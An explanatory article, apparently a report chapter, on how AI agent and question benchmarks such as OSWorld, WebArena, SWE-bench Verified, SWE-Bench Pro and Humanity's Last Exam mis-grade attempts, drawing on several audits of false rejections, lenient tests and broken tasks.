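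Agents also found valid methods that the authors had missed, even for tasks labelled impossible. In one task, the user wants to customise the background of VS Code. The program's own settings don't allow this, so the authors made "impossible" the correct answer. Agents changed the background by installing an extension, and the grader marked them as having failed.

Ordinary tasks had similar problems on a smaller scale. In one, a user asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. Formatting the paragraphs one at a time leaves the empty line unchanged, but selecting both together changes it too. The page looks fine either way, but the files differ. In another, a user wants to join two data files that each start with a row of column headings, but doesn't say whether to keep the second set. Some checks also marked agents' spreadsheet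 formulas wrong when they were equivalent to the expected ones but written differently.

Ambiguous instructions caused further disputes. One task requires a green background but doesn't specify the shade. In another, the agent has to switch off Bluetooth on a computer where Bluetooth is already unavailable, so the agent might reasonably declare the task either complete or impossible.

The reports show how varied the faults are, but they don't reliably show how often each kind occurs. Most came from organisations that build or test agents, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI. A developer has much more reason to complain when a correct attempt fails than to investigate an undeserved pass, so false acceptances may be more common than the list suggests.

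The repairs did not remove every fault. Dong and colleagues audited 57 failed attempts from the repaired version and judged that eight were false rejections and two came from broken tasks. One task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data to display.

### The same benchmark on different computers

Researchers also change OSWorld when they run it, sometimes because they have to. On its *OSWorld* page, XLANG Lab allows them to leave out eight tasks that use Google Drive, because Google may refuse the login when the computer's network address changes, so some results cover 361 tasks and others 369.

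The version of *OSWorld* in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of ready-made AI tests, supports 246 tasks, two thirds of the original. It runs on a lighter simulated computer that lacks Chrome. It also leaves out the Thunderbird tasks, because their login details no longer work and error messages pop up in front of the agent. By default, it excludes tasks that need an internet connection. These choices make the test much less vulnerable to drift, but they also remove most of the web browsing and email that take up much of an office worker's day.

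Small differences in the desktop setup can also affect results. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information*, a set of notes on how the company tested an early computer-use model, mentions that the desktop's dock (the strip of program icons) was on the right of the screen instead of the left. OpenAI had found that this slightly improved the results. The move didn't change the tasks or the graders, and a human user would hardly notice it.

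### A human audit of WebArena-Lite

Many faults come from live websites. WebArena offers a way to test whether grading becomes reliable when researchers control the sites. Its agents work on private copies of a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a map. Nobody redesigns these sites or adds a CAPTCHA, and researchers can reset them before each evaluation.

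*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) examined all 165 tasks in a smaller edition of this benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempted each task under four conditions, with a limit of either 15 or 25 actions, and with or without written guidance on the usual procedure, such as which menu leads to the sales reports. In every condition, it also had a memory aid that tracked its progress.

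WebArena's graders scored the attempts first, and human reviewers went through the failures. The reviewers gave most weight to the state of the website, followed by screenshots, the record of actions and the final answer. The agent's notes about its own progress could never outweigh what had happened on the site. The reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the agent had demonstrably met the requirements. They didn't give credit for half-completed forms or for answers that no page supported.

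| Condition | Passes by the automatic grader | Passes after human review | Failures overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 | 9 of 116 |
| 15 actions, with guidance | 49 | 61 | 12 of 116 |
| 25 actions | 43 | 57 | 14 of 122 |
| 25 actions, with guidance | 51 | 63 | 12 of 114 |
| All attempts | 192 | 239 | 47 of 468 |

The reviewers agreed with 421 of the 468 automatic failures, or 90%. Because the agent failed most of the time, this rate can be high even if the automatic graders reject many successful attempts. They had rejected 47 of the 239 attempts that count as successful after the review, or about 20%. These 47 attempts may involve far fewer than 47 tasks, because each task appears in all four conditions and one bad check could cause four false rejections.

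The errors affected comparisons as well as totals. Without guidance, the automatic score fell from 49 to 43 when the agent had 25 actions instead of 15, which would suggest that the extra actions hurt performance. After the review, the scores were nearly the same, at 58 and 57.

Nobody reviewed the 192 automatic passes, so the audit could not detect false acceptances, and its corrections could only raise the scores. If some of those passes were undeserved, there would be fewer than 239 true successes, and the graders would have missed more than 20% of them. The verdicts also involved human judgement, and a second reviewer checked only ambiguous cases.

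Strict answer matching often caused the disagreements. The agent found the right information but phrased it differently, added a few harmless words, or listed items in a different order when the instruction hadn't specified an order. In other attempts, the agent made the correct change on the website, but the final check didn't detect it.

A third cause was how the attempt ended. In one task, the agent had to find how long it takes to drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. By its fourth step, it had found the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes. It then tried to finish with commands in an invalid format, and the system recorded an error. Whether such an attempt deserves to pass is debatable, because the agent did the research, but a customer who never received the answer wouldn't be satisfied.

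Testers can prevent some formatting disputes by telling the agent which answer format the grader accepts. OpenAI did this in its own WebArena tests, using a separate prompt for each website that also explained how to use the site. This makes the verdicts fairer, but it gives the agent help that the original instruction did not include.

The agent caused most of the failures. In one, it entered the dates for a February sales report but stopped without running the report, and the reviewers upheld the failure. In the highest-scoring condition, 102 attempts still counted as failures after the review. The most common cause, in 32 of them, was that the agent kept scrolling up and down the page without finding new information.

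## What goes wrong when the task is to change real software?

XLANG Lab had to write graders for its OSWorld tasks, but software projects already have automatic tests to check that their code works and keeps working. A benchmark can therefore reuse a real bug together with the tests that came with its fix. SWE-bench does this on a large scale. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported that the best model they tried resolved only 1.96% of its tasks. By early 2026 the best agents were resolving about 80% of a screened version, and it had become important to know whether the remaining failures were due to the agents or the tests.

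### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project keeps its code in a repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a public message describing it. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests. If the project's maintainers approve, they merge the changes into the code.

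Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks that would not install or run, which left 2,294.

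The agent receives the issue text, which averages 195 words, and the repository from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines of code. It does not see the pull request. When the agent finishes, the grader applies its changes to the old code and runs two sets of hidden tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed with the merged fix, so they check whether the agent has resolved the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed on both versions, so they check whether the agent has broken anything that worked before. The agent has to pass every test in both sets. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

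This is an attractive way to build a realistic benchmark because nobody has to invent the tasks, and an agent can pass without editing the same files as the original programmer. The pass-to-pass tests also catch some unwanted side effects that many final-state checks miss.

But the selection procedure runs the tests on only two versions of the code, the old one and the merged fix. This proves that the tests can distinguish those two versions, but not whether they would accept a different correct fix or reject a wrong one.

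### Why tests for one change make a poor general standard

A programmer who writes a test for a pull request is checking one fix and usually knows how it works. The test may call a function that the fix introduced, or compare an error message with wording that the maintainers agreed on. This does little harm inside the project and can be useful, since the test will fail if someone later changes the message by accident. The same test becomes brittle when a benchmark applies it to fixes from agents that never saw the maintainers' discussion.

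OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the maintainers decided to retire it. Their test requires the function to display a specific warning whenever someone uses the setting, and the warning must include the version number in which "copy" will disappear. The maintainers settled the text in the pull request, so the agent would have to guess both their decision and their wording.

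Other tests work well in a benchmark. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user of the mathematics library sympy reports that a function crashes when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The test supplies the same text and checks that the function returns the right expression. Any correct fix should pass, because the test checks only what the user asked for.

### The 2024 screening

OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to separate the fair tasks from the unfair ones. They recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled with particular care. Three developers then reviewed each task separately, rating from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. They removed a task if any of its three reviewers gave a rating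 of 2 or 3.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might be unfair. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, which OpenAI acknowledged was probably too many. In August 2024 the company released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. It also introduced a standard software environment for running the tests, because a slightly wrong set-up had caused some to fail whatever the agent did.

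Long tasks were especially likely to be screened out. The developers estimated that 77.8% of the tasks they reviewed would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, which leaves about 377 longer ones. SWE-bench Verified contains only 45 of these, even though OpenAI included as many as it could. On those figures, about 12% of the longer tasks passed the screening, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones.

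The screening therefore made the benchmark fairer but less like ordinary programming. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for Epoch AI, describes the result as a somewhat biased sample, in which each request is clear and has one definite solution. Most engineers also have to deal with unclear requests that have no single definite solution.

### OpenAI's audit of the tasks that o3 failed

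SWE-bench Verified soon became a standard figure in announcements of new models. Then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes how the company investigated the remaining failures. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw that even one of them reported.

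The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The counts in the table follow from OpenAI's percentages.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they require behaviour that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

Flawed tasks were bound to be over-represented in OpenAI's sample, because it was chosen for difficulty and a test that rejects correct fixes makes a task difficult. The 59.4% is therefore not the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of all 500, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Some of those may have unfair tests that o3 passed anyway, either because it happened to make the same choices as the original programmer or because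 it had seen the solution in training.

The sample was also poorly suited to finding false acceptances, because o3 would probably have passed tasks with lenient tests consistently.

In June 2025, Brand and Denain made two estimates of the benchmark's error rate, both well below OpenAI's later lower bound. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) to be invalid. If the same rate held for the rest of the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the whole benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved, the figure would be 10%.

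OpenAI had more reviewers per task and examined more tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The reviewers' standards also matter. Brand and Denain chose to judge strictly, and they note that a reviewer who relied more on a project's conventions would find fewer invalid tasks. Epoch AI's reviewers noticed the same thing with OSWorld's ambiguous instructions.

### An unnamed function and two missing issues

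One of the tests that OpenAI considers too narrow comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's structure. Python programmers can note what type of value a variable should hold, as in "a: str" for a text variable. A user complained that the diagrams left out these notes and asked for something like "a : String".

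The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function named get_annotation, and the test file begins by importing it. The name does not appear in the issue. Suppose an agent puts equivalent code into an existing function, and the diagrams come out as the user wanted. When the grader loads the test file, Python cannot find get_annotation and stops with an error before running any tests. Every test in that file then counts as failed, including any that the agent's code would have passed.

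A better test would run pyreverse on the user's example and look for the type in the diagram. It would accept the agent's fix as well as the original fix. Its author would still have to decide whether to accept both "String", as in the user's request, and "str", as in the code.

The sympy task that OpenAI uses to illustrate tests that are too wide has a different fault. It concerns a function called nthroot_mod, which looks for whole numbers x that satisfy an equation of the form

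xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

This means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses a solution when a is a multiple of p. In the user's example, n is 5, a is 17 × 17 and p is 17. Both 0⁵ and 17 × 17 leave no remainder when divided by 17, so x = 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. An agent could fix this by adding 0 to the answers whenever a is a multiple of p.

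The merged pull request fixed that issue and two others, and according to its description, the function now also works when p is not prime. Such equations can have solutions that are harder to find. For example, x² ≡ 4 (mod 15) has four solutions below 15 (2, 7, 8 and 13). The benchmark gives the agent only the issue about the missing zero, but its hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested repair correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

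Other tasks have the same problem as the sympy task. *PAIChecker* (2026), a study of how well pull requests match the issues they resolve, found a mismatch in 68 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 13.6%. In a few of them, for instance, the pull request mainly repairs or completes an earlier one. The maintainers had no reason to avoid this, since the link between one issue and one set of tests matters only for benchmarking. A programmer already working on a function may sensibly fix three things in it at once.

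### Estimates for the whole of SWE-bench Verified

Asking six engineers to review every task would be expensive. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two models instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model received the changes to the task's tests and everything the agent is told about the task, but not the repository. It had to imagine competent developers who had not seen the tests or the original fix, and decide whether every reasonable fix they might write would pass. A task counted as overspecified, meaning that its tests require details the instruction leaves open, only if both models classified it that way.

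Aggarwal and Hu first tried this on tasks already labeled overspecified or fair based on human reviews and agents' results. The two models together caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. They then flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. If the models are equally accurate across the whole benchmark, their misses and false alarms roughly cancel out, and the true share is also about 23%. But the trial used only clear cases, so the models' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

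One of their examples comes from Django, a tool for building websites. A form for entering dates crashes if it receives an extremely large year, and the agent has to fix the crash described in the issue. The hidden test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". An agent could reasonably make it return whatever the visitor entered, as it already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

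Aggarwal and Hu also tested whether such requirements had kept correct fixes from passing. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the flagged tasks' tests to remove only the unstated requirements. They accepted a rewritten set only if the old code still failed it and the reference solution passed. They then ran the new tests on 2,186 failed attempts at these tasks from 30 leading entries on the benchmark's public list, leaving out any that had broken existing behaviour. Of these attempts, 61% passed.

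Loosening tests lets more attempts pass even if the original tests were fair. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed attempts on those tasks then passed. In most of the cases they inspected, the attempt fixed the reported bug but missed a closely related one that the original test rightly covered. The higher figure for flagged tasks, 61%, is good evidence that their tests reject many correct fixes, but some of the attempts that passed are probably wrong too. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two judges and also loosened the tests, so it could repeat a judging mistake when loosening them.

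None of these figures includes tests that are too lenient. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so an agent's fix can break another part of the program and still pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, 2025) found that 7.8% of the fixes from three agents counted as correct even though they failed the developers' own test suite. Maintainers may also reject a passing fix for other reasons, as METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows.

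### Longer tasks and longer instructions in SWE-Bench Pro

About a third of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified (161 of 500) need a change of only one or two lines. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro*, a project of the data company Scale AI, to offer tasks closer to commercial programming. It leaves out small edits, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Some tasks could take a professional several days. The full set has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 18 of them private projects owned by startups. Outsiders can examine 731 of the tasks.

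A larger change involves more decisions, and any of them can differ from what the tests expect. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent false rejections by telling the agent more. People rewrote each problem's description and added requirements based partly on the hidden tests. Where the tests call new functions, the task also gives their names and locations in an "interface" section. Reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad, and the team ran the reference solution several times to check that it passed consistently.

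One task is to add a feature to Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, that looks up missing book details in Google Books. The requirements specify which file to change, what web address to use, and the name of a new function, stage_from_google_books. With the same kind of help, an agent could have passed the pylint task. But an agent given these details no longer has to decide how to organise that part of the feature, which a programmer on the project would normally do. Deng and colleagues accept this and say they are measuring how well agents carry out a detailed request, not how well they resolve an ambiguous one.

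In a trial with a limited budget, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with the extra instructions and 8.4% without them. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false rejections, because agents with more freedom write solutions that the tests were not written to accept. This is probably only part of the explanation, since the requirements also describe behaviour that an agent might otherwise leave out, and an attempt that lacks it may deserve to fail. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that even with the extra instructions, the original tests may reject a valid solution.

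### The July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited the tasks as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit's results.

An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 that looked suspicious. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. AI agents explored each project's code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, repeating this several times per task. A researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own opinion before reading the automated analysis. They judged 249 to be broken.

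The two results are 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 tasks, which OpenAI summarises as about 30%. This is a better estimate for a whole benchmark than the February figure, because the filter started with every public task and not only the difficult ones. It could still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through. Using the method described above, Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the same 731 tasks for overspecified tests alone, but they could not measure false alarms on this benchmark because they had no tasks known to be fair.

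OpenAI calls a task "broken" if it has any serious flaw, including tests that are too lenient. Most of the flaws belong to four types.

| Type of flaw | What is wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require a detail of implementation that the instruction leaves open | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The instruction omits a requirement that the agent could not reasonably infer | False rejection |
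| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature | False acceptance |
| Misleading prompt | The instruction points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False rejection |

In February, OpenAI had called overly strict tests "narrow tests" and underspecified prompts "wide tests". The change from "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts" shifts the blame from the tests to the instruction, but a benchmark author can fix either one. In the sympy task, the author could remove the tests for the two issues missing from the description, or add those issues to the description.

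In one task, the instruction contradicts the hidden test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* names the project as Open Library. The agent has to write code that turns entries in a book's table of contents into lines of text. The instruction specifies the spacing exactly, and its example for a first chapter starts with one space, followed by a vertical bar. The hidden test expects two spaces, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly fails.

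That instruction is clearly specific. SWE-Bench Pro's detailed requirements save agents from guessing what the tests check, but the requirements must match the tests exactly, and each additional line is another chance for a mistake.

OpenAI attributes the flaws to the tasks' origin in real software projects, where maintainers and contributors often work out what they want in long discussions, so the original description, the merged code and the tests may not match. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro without naming a replacement, and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

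### Why another audit found mostly lenient tests

Jonathan Gabor had objected to SWE-Bench Pro months earlier, publishing an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February. *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes a similar method that Gabor had already used on Terminal-Bench 2, a newer edition of the command-line benchmark. In that earlier audit, Claude Opus 4.5 read each task's instruction, files, reference solution and tests, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. Gabor then checked the tasks with low ratings and dismissed two of the 15 flaws the model had reported. The SWE-Bench Pro audit also looked for tests that were too strict.

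Gabor found strict tests, but lenient ones were more common. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, people with an invitation should be able to register without giving an email address. Both relevant tests supply an address, so they would not detect the failure if an agent left in place the old rule requiring one from everyone.

Such a test can still qualify as a fail-to-pass test. Suppose a merged change adds an input to an existing function, and the programmer updates the old tests to supply it. The updated tests fail on the old code, which does not accept the extra input, and pass on the new code. They therefore qualify, even though they don't check what the new input is for. Gabor suspected that SWE-Bench Pro contained many changes in which programmers had edited existing tests this way but added no new ones.

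In another task, the reference solution itself is wrong. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, has an operator that should report whether a value is missing from a list. The original programmer made it do the opposite, and the benchmark uses the code and tests from before the project corrected the mistake. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the correct answer is "true". The hidden test requires "false", so an agent has to reproduce the bug to pass.

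Gabor's findings and OpenAI's can both be right, partly because Gabor and OpenAI selected tasks differently. OpenAI's filter relied in part on records of failed attempts, which draw a reviewer's attention to tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient are easier to miss because they produce passes, which look like success. A random sample doesn't favor either kind of task.

What counts as a flaw also differs. A reviewer who asks whether the tests cover the whole instruction will often find gaps in SWE-Bench Pro, because its requirements are long. Gabor noticed that many of them describe details of the reference solution that no test checks. Such a gap produces a wrong verdict only if an agent gets the untested part wrong. In the NodeBB task, an agent that removes the email rule rightly passes. The number of tasks with lenient tests may therefore be much larger than the number of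 undeserved passes.

Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, counted wrong verdicts instead of flawed tasks. It chose 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and used a model to judge whether each attempt solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. Like OpenAI's results, these point to overly strict tests as a larger problem than lax ones, but they depend on a small sample of tasks and on the judge's accuracy.

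A task can have both faults. For example, a test might require a function name that the instruction never mentions, then check only that the function returns a list. It would reject a correct function with a different name but accept a useless one that returns any list under the expected name. An audit's label for this task depends on which fault its reviewers consider more important. OpenAI's engineers often gave a task several labels, and they chose low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of the public tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the AI agents' review found.

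## Do more realistic benchmarks have more grading errors?

The audits of OSWorld and SWE-bench found many errors, but those audits alone can't show that realism caused them. Epoch AI considers OSWorld's rate of serious errors, about 10% of tasks, ordinary for an AI benchmark. If question benchmarks, which have no desktop, website or code to grade, have errors just as often, the cause may be that any good test is hard to write.

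### Error rates in plain question benchmarks

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to virology. Its grader only compares letters, so almost any error must lie in the question, the options or the answer key. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts judged whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key listed that option. Where they could, they traced the question to its original source.

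More than 9% of the sampled questions were faulty. The sample gives every subject equal weight, although some subjects have many more questions than others. After adjusting for this, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Error rates vary widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions had errors, most often a wrong answer in the key.

Many faults arose when MMLU's makers copied questions from textbooks, exams and websites. Some college chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source, and copying them turned part of the question into option A and lost the real option D. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it. The law questions assume US law without mentioning it. These faults resemble those in SWE-bench, where tests that made sense inside a software project become unfair outside it.

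Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 older benchmarks to make "platinum" versions on which a perfect score is possible. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the stored answer. They removed badly written questions and corrected the stored answer when it was the only error. This method misses a faulty question when every model gives the stored answer, so the figures are minimums.

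| Benchmark | Questions in the sample | Removed or corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the three logic benchmarks | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| High-school maths questions from MMLU | 270 | 2 | 1% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems in words) | 300 | 27 | 9% |
| SVAMP (simpler maths problems in words) | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Three reading-comprehension benchmarks | 750 | 209 | 28% |
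| VQA v2.0 (questions about photographs) | 600 | 352 removed | 59% |

The paper's introduction gives a rate of 5% for GSM8K, but its detailed counts come to 9%.

Some of the errors are very simple. In one SVAMP problem, someone has 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there are, but the stored answer is 2. A question about a photograph is whether a baby has socks on, which nobody could tell from the picture.

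Reading comprehension has a high rate of grading errors because, as Vendrow and colleagues found, many of the questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. The Summary sheet in the travel job is hard to grade for the same reason, but these questions involve only a short passage of text and no software.

OSWorld's 10% therefore falls well within the range for question benchmarks. But that range is so wide that being inside it means little.

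### Humanity's Last Exam and the effect of selecting hard questions

The questions in these older benchmarks are mostly easy for current models. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult academic questions, written by nearly 1,000 specialists, with short or multiple-choice answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, describes how the organisers checked it. They had students from leading US universities work through 200 questions in full, used the results to revise the collection, and repeated the check on 200 new ones. When a student reported an error, the students, the organisers and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The organisers estimate that experts disagree with the stored answer to 15.4% of the public questions.

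*The Answer Is Not the Argument (2026)* reports a similar figure for physics. Its reviewers looked closely at 99 questions that required several steps of reasoning and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

The exam's high error rate may partly come from how the organisers selected questions. They sent a question to human review only if leading models failed to answer it, or did worse than chance when it was multiple-choice. A question with a wrong stored answer passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Suppose, using an invented rate, that 3% of 70,000 submitted questions had wrong stored answers. Nearly all of those 2,100 questions would pass, and they would make up about 16% of the 13,000. Human reviewers would then remove some of them, but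 the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 exam questions and approved only 668 without changes. They revised 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 73% that were revised or classed as uncertain are faulty. Some of the revised questions had errors only in the written explanation, which graders ignore. The experts could not establish whether the uncertain questions were valid, and some may be sound. Zhai and colleagues left out doubtful questions because they considered it worse to include a bad question than to lose a good one.

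They did find many clearly wrong answers. In one medical question, the answer key placed the damage that caused an eye-muscle paralysis in the wrong part of the brainstem. A more realistic version of the question, with a patient's record and scans, would have the same error if its author used the same key.

### An audit of 150 failed runs

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited five agent benchmarks using the same procedure, which makes their audit more useful for comparing benchmarks than separate audits by different teams. They examined 150 attempts, choosing only ones that the benchmarks had scored as failures, from public recordings that included the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. OSWorld supplied 57 of the attempts, and four web benchmarks supplied the rest.

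One of these was WebArena, which uses private copies of websites. VisualWebArena adds tasks that involve pictures. WorkArena consists of office tasks in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage requests, equipment and staff records. In AssistantBench, agents research questions on the live web.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately labelled every attempt as a genuine failure, a false rejection, a broken task or unclear, and gave a cause for each genuine failure. They disagreed on the label or the cause for 74 attempts. Human reviewers examined all of these, plus 30 on which the models had agreed. The reviewers worked in two groups, and neither group saw the other's labels or the models'. If the groups agreed, their label became final, and otherwise a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 attempts kept the label the models had agreed on.

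Dong and colleagues concluded that 122 of the 150 failures were genuine and five were unclear. The other 23 (15.3% of the 150) were wrong verdicts, of which 16 (10.7%) were false rejections and seven (4.7%) came from broken tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the 15.3% figure is 10.4% to 22.0%.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures audited | False rejections | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
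|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of files and programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Answer compared with a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

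WebArena and AssistantBench have the same rate for different reasons. None of the audited WebArena tasks was broken, but the text matching rejected five correct answers. In one case, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts on a book forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five of these posts, but its answer was marked wrong.

AssistantBench had no false rejections in the sample, but five attempts ran into search engines that no longer worked or CAPTCHAs that blocked the agent. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, switched to Google and hit a CAPTCHA. More flexible answer matching would not have helped, because the agent never reached the information it needed.

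OSWorld's scripts erred mostly by rejecting valid solutions that differed from the expected one. VisualWebArena's checks also compare the result with a specific one the author expected, and they rejected three successful attempts.

WorkArena is the most interesting case because it is realistic and had no detected wrong verdicts. The agent works in software that real companies use, and the result is stored in named fields of a record. If a task asks for a high-priority ticket assigned to a certain technician, the agent can create it through any menu or search page. There are few ways to record the result, however, so the script only has to check the priority and the technician's name. Most of WorkArena's audited failures were plainly the agents' fault. For example, one agent clicked a link labelled "ALL RESULTS" 27 times although the page kept showing that there were no results.

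### How much the WorkArena result can support

A sample of 24 failure verdicts with no errors is too small to prove that WorkArena's grader is reliable. If 10% of its failure verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08). The 95% confidence interval for its error rate extends to almost 14%. WebArena's rate is also uncertain, since the same method gives an interval of about 10% to 42% for five errors in 23.

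Even so, the difference between the two benchmarks is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If WorkArena and WebArena had the same underlying rate of grading errors, all five errors would fall among WebArena's 23 failures only about 2% of the time. The 2% figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because five benchmarks allow ten such comparisons and this is one of the most extreme.

A more serious problem is that a grader can wrongly reject an attempt only if the agent has succeeded. If agents rarely completed the WorkArena tasks, the benchmark's grading scripts had few chances to make this mistake. The audit would then find few such errors even if the scripts were quite strict.

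The audit also couldn't detect false acceptances, because Dong and colleagues didn't examine any attempts that had passed. In WebArena, for example, Zhu and colleagues found text-matching errors that had raised agents' scores. WorkArena's scripts might also wrongly pass attempts if they read the right fields but miss damage elsewhere in the system.

### Why error rates are hard to compare

OSWorld's two published error rates could both be right, because one is a share of tasks and the other a share of failures. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, while Dong and colleagues found wrong verdicts in 17.5% of failures. Suppose that 10 tasks in 100 are faulty and no agent can pass them. An agent that scores 43% fails 57 tasks, and the 10 faulty tasks account for 17.5% of those failures.

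The rate per failure also depends on how good the agents are. Let s be the share of attempts that truly succeed, and r the share of these successes that the grader rejects. If the grader never passes a bad attempt, the share of failures that are wrong is

sr / (sr + 1 − s)

The same grader can look much worse when the agent is better, because grading errors make up a larger share of the recorded failures. If a grader rejects 10% of successful attempts, these errors make up about 2% of recorded failures for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, and about 29% for one that succeeds 80% of the time. Vendrow and colleagues found a similar pattern in old question benchmarks that models had nearly mastered. In most of them, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' remaining failures.

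Better agents can also reveal existing grading errors. If an agent can't open the right program, nobody learns whether the grading script would have accepted an unusual solution made with it. An early audit may therefore find fewer errors than a later one, even if the tasks haven't changed. This affects comparisons between simple and realistic benchmarks, because models usually master the simple ones first.

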